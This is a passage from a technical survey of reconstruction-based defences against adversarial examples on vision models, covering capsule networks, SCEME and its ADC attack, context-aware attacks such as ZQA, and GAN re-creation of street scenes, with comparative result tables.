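Here δ is the perturbation and c is the step size. The first step raises ℓ, the classification loss for the true label, to make the network misclassify the image. The second lowers d, the distance between the image and its reconstruction from the newly predicted class. The clip operation keeps the perturbation within the limit, and β sets the balance between the two aims.

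Qin and colleagues also tried minimising a single weighted sum of the two aims, like the L + λE in the first section, but found that alternating steps gave a stronger attack. They tuned β for each network and dataset and reported the setting that was worst for the defence.

On MNIST, the capsule network's undetected rate rose from 0% under PGD to 37.9%. On SVHN, nearly every attack changed the label and passed the test. Frosst and colleagues had already found, using a simpler version of the attack, that the test could not detect strong attacks on SVHN.

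When an attacker wants the capsule network to output a particular label, avoiding detection lowers the attack's success rate from 86% to 50.7% on MNIST, but only from 55% to 53.7% on Fashion-MNIST and from 84% to 82% on SVHN. Qin and colleagues emphasise that avoiding detection makes the attack much less successful at changing the label, which fits the MNIST result but not the other two.

The defence works better when the attacker does not know the weights. Qin and colleagues trained a substitute network with the same design, attacked it, and fed the resulting images to the original. On MNIST, 2.4% of these reconstructive attacks fooled the capsule network undetected, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary network that decodes the winning group and 8.9% for the one that decodes the whole layer.

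The evidence on whether the label helps the reconstruction test is mixed. On CIFAR-10, a capsule network that decoded only the winning vector missed fewer attacks than one that decoded all the vectors. When attackers aimed at a particular label, the ordinary network with a winning group also did better than the one that used the whole layer. But when attackers accepted any wrong label, the network with a winning group missed more reconstructive attacks on MNIST, as the table shows.

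### Whether successful attacks resemble the target class

Frosst and colleagues noticed that several house numbers altered to be classified as "0" actually looked like a "0". Counting such images as undetected attacks unfairly lowers the defence's measured detection rate.

Qin and colleagues supported this with randomly chosen adversarial examples from SVHN. Many of those made to attack the capsule network resembled the target digit, but few of those made to attack ordinary networks did. The researchers also compared attack success rates between pairs of classes on Fashion-MNIST. Success against the capsule network depended strongly on how similar the two kinds of clothing look, while success against the ordinary networks varied much less from pair to pair.

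The researchers had judged the resemblance themselves, so they then tested it on other people. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger version of the defence for this study. It keeps the threshold and adds two tests:

- The predicted class must give the smallest reconstruction error of all the classes.
- When the network classifies the reconstruction, it must assign the same label as it did to the input.

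They trained the network to pass the second test on clean images. The decoder also received extra vectors for the background.

With these additions, 28.9% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 fooled the classifier and passed all three tests, at a 5% false-positive rate and with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The figures for two earlier detection methods were 97.8% and 98.4%.

To study resemblance to the target class, Qin and colleagues had five people label each of 1,500 house-number images and counted an answer only when all five agreed. Participants gave the target label to 69.7% of undetected attacks made without access to the network's weights, and to 14.3% of comparable attacks on an ordinary network.

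This supports the claim for house numbers, but the effect was weaker when the attacker knew the weights, which is when it matters most for the defence. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images did not reliably resemble the target class. Resemblance also probably does not explain most of the Carlini–Wagner attacks that passed the original test on SVHN, because that attack minimises the change needed to produce a wrong label.

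### Attacking the votes

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected that capsule networks had looked robust because routing obscures the gradients that attackers follow. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and a capsule network's to 17.3%.

Their attack avoids the routing. Each vote already belongs to a class, so the attack averages the votes for each class, uses the length of this average as the class's score, and follows the gradient of these scores. This reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83% with the same limit on pixel changes.

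Gu and colleagues then used the votes in the first step of the Reconstructive Attack and kept the second step, which lowers the reconstruction error. The capsule network's undetected rate rose from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST, from 78.2% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network that decodes only the winning group had an undetected rate of 81.2%, so the capsule network lost its advantage there once an attack took its design into account.

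Gu and colleagues' results also differ from those of Qin and colleagues for ordinary PGD on MNIST. They report that 33.1% of the attacks on the capsule network went undetected, compared with 0% in the earlier paper, and do not discuss the difference. Their perturbations may have been smaller, since the attack also changed fewer labels (77.9%, compared with 99%). If so, noise would have contributed less to the reconstruction error.

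Gu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to call capsule networks more robust than ordinary ones. They tested only the version with a single threshold, so their results do not show how well the three combined tests would withstand an attack on the votes.

### Adversarial patches

Deng, Rahman and Wright applied the threshold test to patches in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020). They expected patches to be easier to detect than small perturbations, because people notice patches easily and an attacker has to make one patch work on many images.

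Deng and colleagues optimised each patch over many images with random positions, rotations and sizes, so that the classifier would assign one chosen label to all of them. They optimised the naive patch only against the classifier, and the adaptive patch also to lower the reconstruction error. They tried 14 weights for the reconstruction error and reported the most successful. They used the test images themselves to set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate.

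They compared an ordinary network, a capsule network that used a different routing method from the one above, and an improved version of that capsule network. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of patched images that fooled the classifier, and the second is the share that fooled it and also passed the test.

| Dataset and network | Naive patch | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|
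| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3% / 0.1% | 0.3% / 0.2% |
| MNIST, capsule | 5.2% / 0.3% | 2.5% / 0.6% |
| MNIST, improved capsule | 2.6% / 0.1% | 1.7% / 0.6% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 2.6% / 1.9% | 3.5% / 2.6% |
| SVHN, capsule | 14.7% / 2.3% | 12.2% / 10.6% |
| SVHN, improved capsule | 16.2% / 6.5% | 14.2% / 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 30.7% / 23.5% | 44.9% / 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, capsule | 56.5% / 27.1% | 56.8% / 47.2% |
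| CIFAR-10, improved capsule | 38.0% / 24.8% | 36.5% / 29.4% |

The very low rates on MNIST are mainly due to the classifiers, which the patches rarely fooled. Judging the test itself requires comparing the two numbers in each cell. For the first capsule network, about 5% of the successful naive patches passed the test on MNIST, 16% on SVHN and 48% on CIFAR-10. For successful adaptive patches, the figures were 22%, 87% and 83%.

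Deng and colleagues conclude that the test remains partly effective against adaptive patches, and more so than against adaptive perturbations. On CIFAR-10, however, it detected only about a fifth of the successful adaptive patches, whichever network they used. These patches covered 40% of the image, because smaller ones did not fool the classifiers. Patch defences for object detectors must find much smaller patches, such as the printed square that hid people from YOLOv2. Deng and colleagues added every patch digitally and did not test printed ones.

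### Who controls the latent code

In a capsule network, the same encoder produces the latent code and assigns the label, so an attacker who alters the image can influence the label, the code and the reconstruction at once. The Reconstructive Attack uses this to find an image that the network labels "9" and whose "9" vector decodes into something close to the original "4". ABS avoids this weakness by running a new search for each code.

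In the example of the "4", with the threshold at 5, the attacker has to change the image by at least 1 in the L2 norm, because every picture of a "9" that the decoder can produce is at least 6 away from the original. This limit holds whatever code the encoder supplies.

A threshold of 6.5 removes that protection. The attacker only has to change the label and steer the code towards the nearest "9", and a very small perturbation may be enough for both. ABS would still classify the image as a "4", because it compares the distances for both digits, and the distance is 4 for "4" and 6 for "9". The threshold test uses only the distance for "9", which is below 6.5, so it accepts the image.

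The threshold also tends to be higher for harder datasets. Deng and colleagues found that reconstruction errors were larger and more varied on SVHN and CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. To keep false alarms at 5%, the defender must set a higher threshold, which lets more wrong reconstructions pass. This probably explains much of the decline on harder datasets.

Even the distance of 6 is uncertain in a real capsule network, because the decoder may be able to draw a "4" from the "9" vector. During training, the decoder receives that vector only for images of a "9", so training doesn't constrain what it draws from the unusual vectors an attack can produce. ABS penalises unusual codes through its KL term, but the capsule test has no such penalty.

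*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* requires the predicted class to have the smallest reconstruction error, which brings back the comparison between classes. But the codes for the other classes still come from the encoder, so an attacker could try to spoil the code for "4" as well. Qin and colleagues left this aim out of their adaptive attack because including it made the attack weaker. They suspect that it conflicted with lowering the error of the predicted class, since all the reconstructions share the background vectors.

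The problem extends beyond capsule networks. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes a related argument about tests that recognise AI-generated images by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, since an attacker with access to the autoencoder can design a perturbation specifically against it.

Photographs with several objects are also hard to reconstruct because the decoder has to rebuild the whole image from the vector of a single class. Qin and colleagues call this approach misguided for photographic datasets such as ImageNet, where images often contain objects other than the labelled one. Deng and colleagues suggest that the network should first learn to separate the object from its background. An object detector already does part of this when it draws a box around each object.

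## Checking each detected region against what its label predicts

An object detector already divides an image into regions, so a defence can test each region separately instead of rebuilding the whole image from one label. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCEME, a defence of this kind for Faster R-CNN. For every region proposal, SCEME collects numbers that describe the region and its surroundings. An autoencoder for the predicted class then reconstructs those numbers, and SCEME flags the region as attacked if the reconstruction error is high.

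SCEME tests the label as analysis by synthesis does, but it reconstructs features rather than an image of what the label describes.

The motivating example is a stop sign with stickers that make the detector classify it as a speed limit sign. Stop signs usually stand at junctions, near stop lines, zebra crossings and street nameplates, where speed limit signs are rare. A person would notice that a speed limit sign looks out of place there, and SCEME is meant to learn similar associations from ordinary photographs.

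### From region proposals to context profiles

SCEME starts from the region proposals of a trained Faster R-CNN, whose weights stay fixed. The detector represents each proposal as a list of features, r, taken from its feature map. SCEME treats each proposal as a node in a graph, connects every node to every other, and adds one more node for the whole scene.

Each region then receives two messages. The first is a weighted sum of all other regions' features. A learned attention mechanism sets the weights by comparing position, size and appearance. For the stop sign, the zebra crossing might get a large weight and a distant tree a small one. The second message contains the features of the whole scene.

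A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that updates a stored list of numbers, combines each message with the region's own features. In the usual form of the GRU, the updated features are

h = γ_u ⊙ r + (1 − γ_u) ⊙ c

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The candidate c is a new list computed from the message and from γ_r ⊙ r. All the gate values in γ_u and γ_r lie between 0 and 1. If an entry of the update gate γ_u is 0.9, the GRU keeps 90% of the old feature and takes 10% from the candidate. The reset gate γ_r controls how much of the old feature enters the candidate.

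SCEME uses one GRU for the message from the other regions and another for the message from the scene. It averages their outputs and learns to predict labels and boxes from the result. During training, it randomly blanks out some of each region's own features so that the network has to rely more on context.

The defence then uses the gates themselves. The context profile of a region is

x = [r, γ_u1, γ_u2, γ_r1, γ_r2]

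with two gates from each GRU. The gate values show how strongly the surroundings changed the region's description, so they represent context only indirectly. Nothing in the profile explicitly lists the other objects in the scene.

### One autoencoder per class

Li and colleagues collected context profiles from clean images, grouped them by the label Faster R-CNN had assigned, and trained one autoencoder per class. At test time, SCEME passes each region's profile to the autoencoder for its predicted class and flags the region if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

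In the stop sign example, the attack changes the label, so SCEME sends the sign's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which has learned to compress profiles of those signs in their usual surroundings. The altered sign still has some features of a stop sign, and its gates reflect a junction. If the autoencoder reconstructs this combination poorly, SCEME raises an alarm.

SCEME runs only the autoencoder of the predicted class, so unlike ABS it cannot restore the label "stop sign".

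To detect hiding attacks, SCEME uses a separate autoencoder trained on background regions. When the detector rejects a proposal as background, SCEME passes the proposal's profile to this autoencoder, which should reconstruct it badly if the region contains a hidden pedestrian. SCEME can therefore check for a missed pedestrian even though the detector reports no box, but only if the detector's first stage still proposes a box around the pedestrian.

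### Results on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO

Li and colleagues tested miscategorisation, hiding and appearing attacks, each in a digital and a physical form. The digital attacks made small changes to pixels inside the object's box. The physical attacks used sticker patterns with printable colours and smooth transitions, confined to the object's surface. They pasted these stickers into the images digitally instead of printing and photographing them. They argue that this favours the attacker, who controls exactly how the sticker appears.

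The main baseline was Feature Squeezing, which reduces an image's colour depth, smooths the image, and flags it if a classifier's prediction changes too much. A second version of SCEME reconstructed only the region features r, without the gates.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the AUC for digital attacks first, then for physical ones.

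| Dataset and defence | Miscategorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Feature Squeezing | 0.724 / 0.779 | 0.620 / 0.661 | 0.597 / 0.653 |
| VOC, SCEME without gates | 0.866 / 0.947 | 0.976 / 0.964 | 0.828 / 0.927 |
| VOC, SCEME | 0.938 / 0.973 | 0.981 / 0.976 | 0.869 / 0.970 |
| COCO, Feature Squeezing | 0.681 / 0.699 | 0.682 / 0.687 | 0.578 / 0.540 |
| COCO, SCEME without gates | 0.901 / 0.972 | 0.976 / 0.954 | 0.810 / 0.971 |
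| COCO, SCEME | 0.959 / 0.989 | 0.984 / 0.968 | 0.886 / 0.989 |

SCEME scores above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests and does worst on digital appearing attacks. None of these attacks was adapted to the defence.

The comparison with Feature Squeezing is probably too favourable to SCEME. Li and colleagues computed the attacks against Faster R-CNN but ran Feature Squeezing on a separately trained classifier that received cropped objects. If an attack did not fool that classifier, squeezing the image would hardly change the classifier's prediction, so Feature Squeezing would not detect the attack.

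Another test used 1,000 stop signs from COCO that attacks had caused Faster R-CNN to mislabel. SCEME found 54% of them with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of clean regions (the false-positive rate), 74% at 1%, and 89% at 5%. Without the gates, it found 33%, 64% and 83% at the same rates. Feature Squeezing found 8% at a false-positive rate of 10%, slightly worse than flagging regions at random.

This test differs from the speed limit example because COCO has no class for speed limit signs. Li and colleagues trained autoencoders for only eleven of its 80 classes, including person, car, bowl and giraffe, and tested false labels from those classes. A stop sign labelled as a giraffe is much more out of place than one labelled as another road sign, so the speed limit attack may be harder to detect than the results suggest.

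### How much the context contributes

The version without gates already performs well. Adding the gates raises the AUC by at most 0.08, and by less than 0.02 for hiding attacks. Most of the success therefore comes from the region's own features rather than from the explicit model of relations. Those features still carry some context, because each feature in a deep network depends on a large part of the image.

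Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of context: other proposals over the same object, other objects, the background, and the scene as a whole. They examined how the results for the first two varied with image content, rather than removing each kind of context in turn.

- With one to three proposals over an altered object in VOC, the AUC for digital miscategorisation was 0.830. With nine to twelve proposals it was 0.950. On COCO it rose from 0.896 to 0.988.
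- False objects that overlapped a real one were easier to detect. For digital appearing attacks on VOC, the AUC rose from 0.748 without overlap to 0.924 at an IoU between 0.4 and 0.5.
- More objects in the scene did not help consistently. For digital miscategorisation on VOC, the AUC was 0.927 with one object, 0.888 with three and 0.912 with six.

The last result suggests that SCEME does not work mainly by detecting objects that do not belong together. It detects the attack at least as well when the image contains only one object and there are no others to compare it with.

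The first result may have a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues count an attack as detected if SCEME flags at least one proposal over the altered object. An object with twelve proposals therefore has twelve chances to exceed the threshold, even if the proposals provide no useful context for one another.

### False alarms across many regions

The same effect raises the number of false alarms, because every clean region is another chance to exceed the threshold. If a test flags a clean region with probability p, and an image has n independent regions, the probability of at least one false alarm is

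1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% false alarm rate per region and 20 regions, 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of clean images would raise at least one false alarm. To limit false alarms to 5% of images, the rate per region would have to fall to about 0.26%. In the stop sign test, SCEME detected between 54% and 67% of the attacks at rates near that level.

With Faster R-CNN's 300 proposals, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per region would produce at least one false alarm in about 26% of clean images if the regions were independent. But many regions cover the same object and all come from the same scene, so false alarms tend to occur together and affect fewer images than this estimate.

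An attack can also cause a false alarm on an untouched object. In one example, altering a horse changed the context profile of a person nearby, and SCEME flagged the person too. Li and colleagues report that this rarely happens. These false alarms matter little if the system rejects the whole image, but more if it discards only the flagged regions.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) later tested SCEME on whole images in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, scoring each image by its highest region error. On VOC, the AUC was 0.93 for miscategorisation, 0.95 for hiding and 0.87 for appearing attacks. These values are close to the per-region results, so scoring by image does not weaken the defence much. But the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms for practical use.

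### Attacks on the proposal stage

Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker alters only one object or background region and does not interfere with the proposals. They justified the second assumption by stating, incorrectly, that no attacks on the proposal stage existed.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) had already described such an attack, called R-AP, in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*. One part of its loss lowers the objectness scores of proposals that cover real objects, and the other shifts and resizes their boxes so that they no longer fit the objects. On 3,000 COCO images, R-AP reduced the mAP of one Faster R-CNN model from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) also describes a loss that reduces the number of proposals over objects and distorts the rest.

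Such attacks threaten SCEME because it builds its graph from the proposals. If no proposal covers a pedestrian, SCEME has no profile to pass to the background autoencoder. In SCEME's own tests, hiding attacks left an object without any proposal less than 1% of the time, but those attacks were not designed to suppress proposals. If an attack distorted the proposals instead, SCEME would still have profiles to test, but they would describe the wrong parts of the image.

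A defence can also look for missing objects without using proposals from the full image. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, run the detector on parts of the image and gradually enlarge them. In a clean image, an object found in a small part should remain detectable in a larger one. If a person disappears when the part grows to include a patch, the method reports an attack. The method does not reconstruct anything, and it is slow because it runs the detector repeatedly.

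### An attack on SCEME itself

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), several of whom had also worked on SCEME, designed an adaptive attack against it in *ADC*. The attack has to make the detector give a false output while keeping the reconstruction error of every region low.

Minimising a single sum of the two losses is difficult here. The predicted label determines which autoencoder tests a region, so the second loss can change abruptly during the attack. SCEME's autoencoders are also separate from the detector, which prevents gradients from passing directly between them. ADC therefore works in three steps:

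1. It changes the image until the detector gives the false output, as an ordinary attack would.
2. It takes the context profiles of the resulting image and alters them directly, without changing any pixels, to lower the autoencoders' errors.
3. It changes the image again so that the detector produces these altered profiles and still gives the false output.

For the stop sign, the first step produces the label "speed limit". The second finds a nearby profile that the speed limit autoencoder can reconstruct better, and the third looks for pixel changes that produce this profile. Tramèr and colleagues attacked Deep Bayes in a similar way, by matching the features of one image to those of another.

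ADC could change every pixel by up to 10 of the 256 brightness levels. Yin and colleagues set SCEME's threshold to give false alarms on 10% of clean images. They report how often the attack fooled the detector and how often successful attacks then passed SCEME. The table shows the product of these two rates, which is the share of all attempts that fooled the detector and passed SCEME.

| Dataset and attack | Miscategorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
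|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary attack | 19% | 30% | 39% |
| VOC, ADC | 80% | 86% | 66% |
| COCO, ordinary attack | 11% | 11% | 15% |
| COCO, ADC | 73% | 69% | 57% |

SCEME detects most ordinary attacks on COCO but misses many on VOC, even with one clean image in ten raising a false alarm. It fails against ADC in most cases. Having to evade SCEME still makes the attacker's task somewhat harder. On VOC, for instance, the share of appearing attacks that fooled the object detector fell from 90.51% to 68.20%.

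A stronger version of ADC may well exist. Yin and colleagues ran the first step for ten iterations but the second and third for only one each. They did not report whether more iterations would help.

The attacker does not need the weights of the defended system. In another test on VOC, Yin and colleagues trained a separate copy of the detector and autoencoders on different images from a similar source. Attacks computed on this copy achieved both aims against the original in 81% of attempts at miscategorisation, 74% at hiding and 66% at appearing.

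They also restricted the changes to the target object's box, which matches the original assumption that the attacker alters only one region. The combined success rates on VOC were then 59%, 79% and 33%. The restriction protects best against appearing attacks, but SCEME still misses most of the hiding attacks it was designed to detect. Yin and colleagues tested only digital changes, so they did not test SCEME against stickers designed to evade it.

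Some attacked images contained unplanned changes that made the scene more consistent with the false label. When ADC turned a car into a television, part of the car park became a table. When it turned another car into a bicycle, the detector also reported a person on top of it. ADC tended to succeed less often in images with more objects, perhaps because it then had to keep more relations consistent.

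### Attacks that choose labels to fit the scene

Other attackers plan such changes in advance. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, relabelled or added "helper" objects that often appear with the false label, such as chairs around a false table. They wanted the attacks to work on detectors whose weights they did not know, and did not test them against a defence that checks context.

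In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into ZQA, an attack on context checks. ZQA first counts how often each pair of classes occurs together in the training images. Given a false label for one object, it then chooses labels for the other objects from the classes that occur with that label. In their example, labelling a crosswalk as a boat would clash with a nearby stop sign, so the attack also changes the stop sign's label to water.

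A refined version of the attack accounts for the fact that some labels are easier to produce than others. The attacker measures in advance how often an object of each class can be turned into each other class, and chooses the compatible label most likely to succeed. The attack then uses a single altered image and no trial runs on the target system.

Cai and colleagues tested ZQA against a simple check that raises an alarm if two reported classes never appeared together in training. They used 500 VOC images with two to six objects and attacked Faster R-CNN with changes of up to 30 brightness levels. When they chose all the false labels at random, 35.4% of attacks produced the intended label and passed the check. Compatible labels raised this to 91.6%, and the refined choice to 93.0%. On RetinaNet, which they had not used to compute the changes, the rates were 27.4%, 46.0% and 49.2%.

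The random attack is an easy comparison because it relabels every object at random, which creates many chances for a conflict. An attack that aimed to relabel only the chosen object succeeded in 66.2% of cases on Faster R-CNN, so the check is lenient even without a special attack. This is probably because common classes such as "person" occur with almost everything.

Cai and colleagues did not test ZQA against SCEME, and these results do not show that it would succeed. Their check uses only the list of labels, whereas SCEME also examines each region's features. A set of plausible labels would not necessarily make those features easy to reconstruct. The direct evidence against SCEME comes from ADC.

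The 2021 paper that tested SCEME on whole images also introduced SCENE-BERT, a label-based check that predates both ADC and ZQA. SCENE-BERT describes each object as a word made up of its class and its position in a three-by-three grid. It hides one word at a time and uses a language model to predict it from the others, without using image features. If the model gives the reported object a low probability, the scene is suspicious.

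This makes it compatible with any detector, including YOLO, but less accurate than SCEME overall. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, its AUC was 0.88 for both miscategorisation and appearing attacks, and 0.74 for hiding attacks. On COCO, the AUC for hiding attacks fell to 0.55, because removing one object from a crowded scene usually leaves a plausible one.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that SCENE-BERT cannot detect changes that fit the context, such as a bus labelled as a car. They argue that these mistakes are less dangerous because a self-driving car would still avoid the bus. This argument does not extend to hiding attacks, because a street with four pedestrians is as plausible as one with five, and failing to detect the fifth could be fatal.

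Cai and colleagues suggest responding to ZQA with richer context models and regular updates to the training data and labels. Models that included relative size and position would give the attacker more conditions to satisfy. ADC shows why richer models may not be enough, since SCEME already uses size and position.

### Checking detected boxes in pixels

SCEME is vulnerable to ADC partly because small changes in pixels can cause large changes in features. Decoding each detected box back to pixels and comparing pixels instead of features would avoid this weakness, though an attacker could still target the latent code.

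Deng and colleagues' test compares pixels in this way, but it is for image classifiers. SCEME and SCENE-BERT work with detectors but do not produce pixels. So none of the three provides an adaptive test of a detector that decodes each box back into an image.

Applying a pixel test to boxes would also require a different error measure. Deng and colleagues divide the L2 distance between the image and its reconstruction by the number of pixels. This works when all images have the same size. But if the average squared error per pixel stays the same, the L2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. A box of 100 by 100 pixels would then get half the error of a box of 50 by 50, so with a single threshold, larger boxes could have more error per pixel and still pass. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels would remove this bias.

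If the defence decoded only the reported boxes, it would miss hidden objects even with a correct error measure. One alternative is to re-create the whole scene from the predicted labels, so a missed pedestrian appears as a difference between the re-creation and the photograph.

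## Re-creating a street scene from its predicted labels

In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) re-created whole street scenes from a network's predicted labels and compared the results with the original photographs. The network performs semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class, such as road, car or person, but does not draw boxes or separate one car from another.

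The method is still relevant to object detectors because it re-creates the image from the network's output alone, so a false label leads directly to a false picture, as analysis by synthesis requires. In a capsule network, by contrast, the decoder also receives pose parameters computed from the attacked image, and SCEME reconstructs features of the suspect region itself.

### From labels to a picture

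The re-creation comes from a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other on photographs with correct label maps. The generator G turns a label map y into an image. The discriminator D receives a label map and an image, and estimates the probability that the image is the real photograph x. Training solves

min over G, max over D of E[ log D(y, x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(y, G(y))) ]

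so the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for photographs. At test time, the segmentation network M labels the input, and the generator produces x̂ = G(M(x)). If M labels a pedestrian as a pole, the generator draws a pole where the photograph shows a person.

Lis and colleagues mainly wanted to find unexpected objects, for which the segmentation network has no class. If a sofa is on the road, the network must still give its pixels some label, and the generator then draws whatever that label describes. Earlier methods flagged regions where the predictions were uncertain or that an autoencoder rebuilt badly, but Lis and colleagues found that these regions usually did not match the unexpected objects.

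### Ignoring the colour of a car

The label "car" does not specify a colour, so the generator may draw a blue car where the photograph shows a red one. Subtracting one image from the other would flag the car even though its label is correct.

To find unexpected objects, Lis and colleagues trained a discrepancy network that receives the photograph, the re-creation and the label map, and scores each pixel. They made its training data without pictures of unexpected objects, by giving some objects in the label maps a random wrong class before re-creating the scene. The network learns to mark these objects and to ignore differences elsewhere. For example, many correctly labelled cars are re-created in the wrong colour, so it learns that a difference in colour alone does not indicate an error.

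Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, found unexpected objects without a discrepancy network. They passed both images through the segmentation network and compared the features f at each pixel:

c = 1 − cos( f(x), f(x̂) )

The score c is 0 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. On StreetHazards, a dataset of street scenes with unusual objects, Xia and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 20% over earlier methods in the area under the precision–recall curve.

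Flaws in the generated images also caused false alarms on ordinary objects. Xia and colleagues therefore replaced c with 1 − p wherever the segmentation network's confidence p exceeded a threshold. This makes sense for natural errors, but it would help an attacker, because a false label with 99% confidence could get a score of only 0.01, however much the two images differ. The features also come from the network under attack, the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues exploited in Deep Bayes.

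### Flagging attacked images

For adversarial examples, Lis and colleagues used a simpler comparison than the discrepancy network. They described the original and re-created images by histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which count the directions of edges in small blocks, and measured the L2 distance between the two descriptions. HOG needs no training and depends little on colour, so a red car and a blue car of the same shape have similar descriptions. The distance is a single number for the whole image, so it does not show where the labels are wrong.

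They tested this check on two sets of driving images, Cityscapes and BDD, with two attacks:

- DAG, introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), gives every pixel a false target label and changes the image step by step until as many pixels as possible are wrong. The same algorithm attacks object detectors, with region proposals in place of pixels.
- Houdini uses a loss that combines the network's confidence in its output with a direct measure of how wrong that output is for the task.

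Lis and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of the samples and tested it on the rest. Its only input is one distance per image, so training can do little more than set a threshold.

The baseline was the spatial consistency check from *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018). It cuts pairs of overlapping patches from the image, labels each patch separately, and measures how well the labels agree where the patches overlap. In a clean image they mostly agree. An attack optimised for the full image tends to fail when the network processes only part of it, so the labels disagree.

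Xiao and colleagues used DAG and Houdini to replace the whole label map with an unrelated one, such as a picture of Hello Kitty, a single colour or a street without cars. Against Houdini on Cityscapes, the check reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 with one pair of patches. With five or more pairs, the AUC was 1.00, which left almost no room for improvement by another method.

Re-creation easily catches these attacks. If the labels describe Hello Kitty, the generated image will look nothing like a street. A person looking at the label map would also notice the attack.

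### Hiding only some of the objects

An attacker who wants a car to hit a pedestrian has no reason to change the labels of the sky and buildings. Researchers knew of more selective attacks in 2017. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes how to replace entire regions of a Cityscapes label map with a convenient substitute. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports perturbations that remove one class and leave most other labels unchanged.

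Nakka and Salzmann (2019), who had both worked on the original method, tested the re-creation check against attacks of this kind in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. Their hiding attacks made the network label vehicles and people as the nearest background, such as road or building, while more than 98% of the other pixels kept their labels. The attacks altered the image only in static parts of the scene, never on the hidden objects. A sticker on a building could in principle have a similar effect, though all the tests were digital.

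The table gives the range of AUC values on Cityscapes for four segmentation networks. The last column shows Nakka and Salzmann's own defence, which measures how far the network's internal features lie from those typical of each class and does not reconstruct anything.

| Attack | Spatial consistency | Re-creation | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image changed, all labels targeted | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
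| Patch in the centre, all labels targeted | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Static areas changed, vehicles and people hidden | 0.57–0.61 | 0.69–0.76 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Small static areas changed, vehicles and people hidden | 0.50–0.59 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.87–1.00 |

Re-creation detects attacks perfectly when nearly every label is false, but it is mediocre when the attack hides only the most important objects. Even then, it outperforms spatial consistency, which does little better than chance.

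The re-creation score depends mainly on how many pixels have false labels. Nakka and Salzmann tried central patches of four sizes on one network, PSPNet. The AUC was 0.55 when the patch caused the network to mislabel 3% of the pixels, and it rose to 0.70 at 10%, 0.89 at 27% and 1.00 at 84%. Because the score is a single distance for the whole image, the ordinary differences between a photograph and a generated picture hide small errors.

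A pedestrian 120 pixels tall and 40 wide fills less than 1% of the 1024 by 512 pixel images used in these tests. When hiding attacks on another network, FCN, falsified about 1% of the labels, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.55. Nakka and Salzmann also chose images for the hiding attacks in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area, so attacks in typical street scenes would probably be harder to detect.

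The discrepancy network might do better because it scores each pixel, so a small hidden object would not be averaged away. But Nakka and Salzmann tested only the HOG version.

### Attackers who know about the re-creation

Lis and colleagues claim that the HOG comparison is much harder to attack than a learned one, but they did not test this with an adaptive attack. Nakka and Salzmann call some of their attacks "adaptive" because these search for the most sensitive places in the image, but they do not take the defence into account, so they are not adaptive in the sense used here. There seems to be no published attack designed to defeat the re-creation check.

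Xiao and colleagues also tested the baseline, spatial consistency, against an attacker who knew the defence. They attacked the full image and a random selection of patches together, so that all of them would produce the false labels. The AUC stayed near 1.00, which they attribute to the large number of patches that the defence can choose from. A check that compared the labels before and after blurring the image fell to an AUC of 0 in some adaptive tests. However, spatial consistency later failed against hiding attacks that made no attempt to evade it. The attacker in the earlier test had wanted to replace the whole label map.

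An adaptive attack on re-creation could minimise

L + λ ‖h(x) − h(G(M(x)))‖²

where h computes the HOG description, and L and λ have the same meaning as in the first section. Choosing a single label for each pixel blocks the gradients, but an attacker could feed the generator the label probabilities instead while computing the attack.

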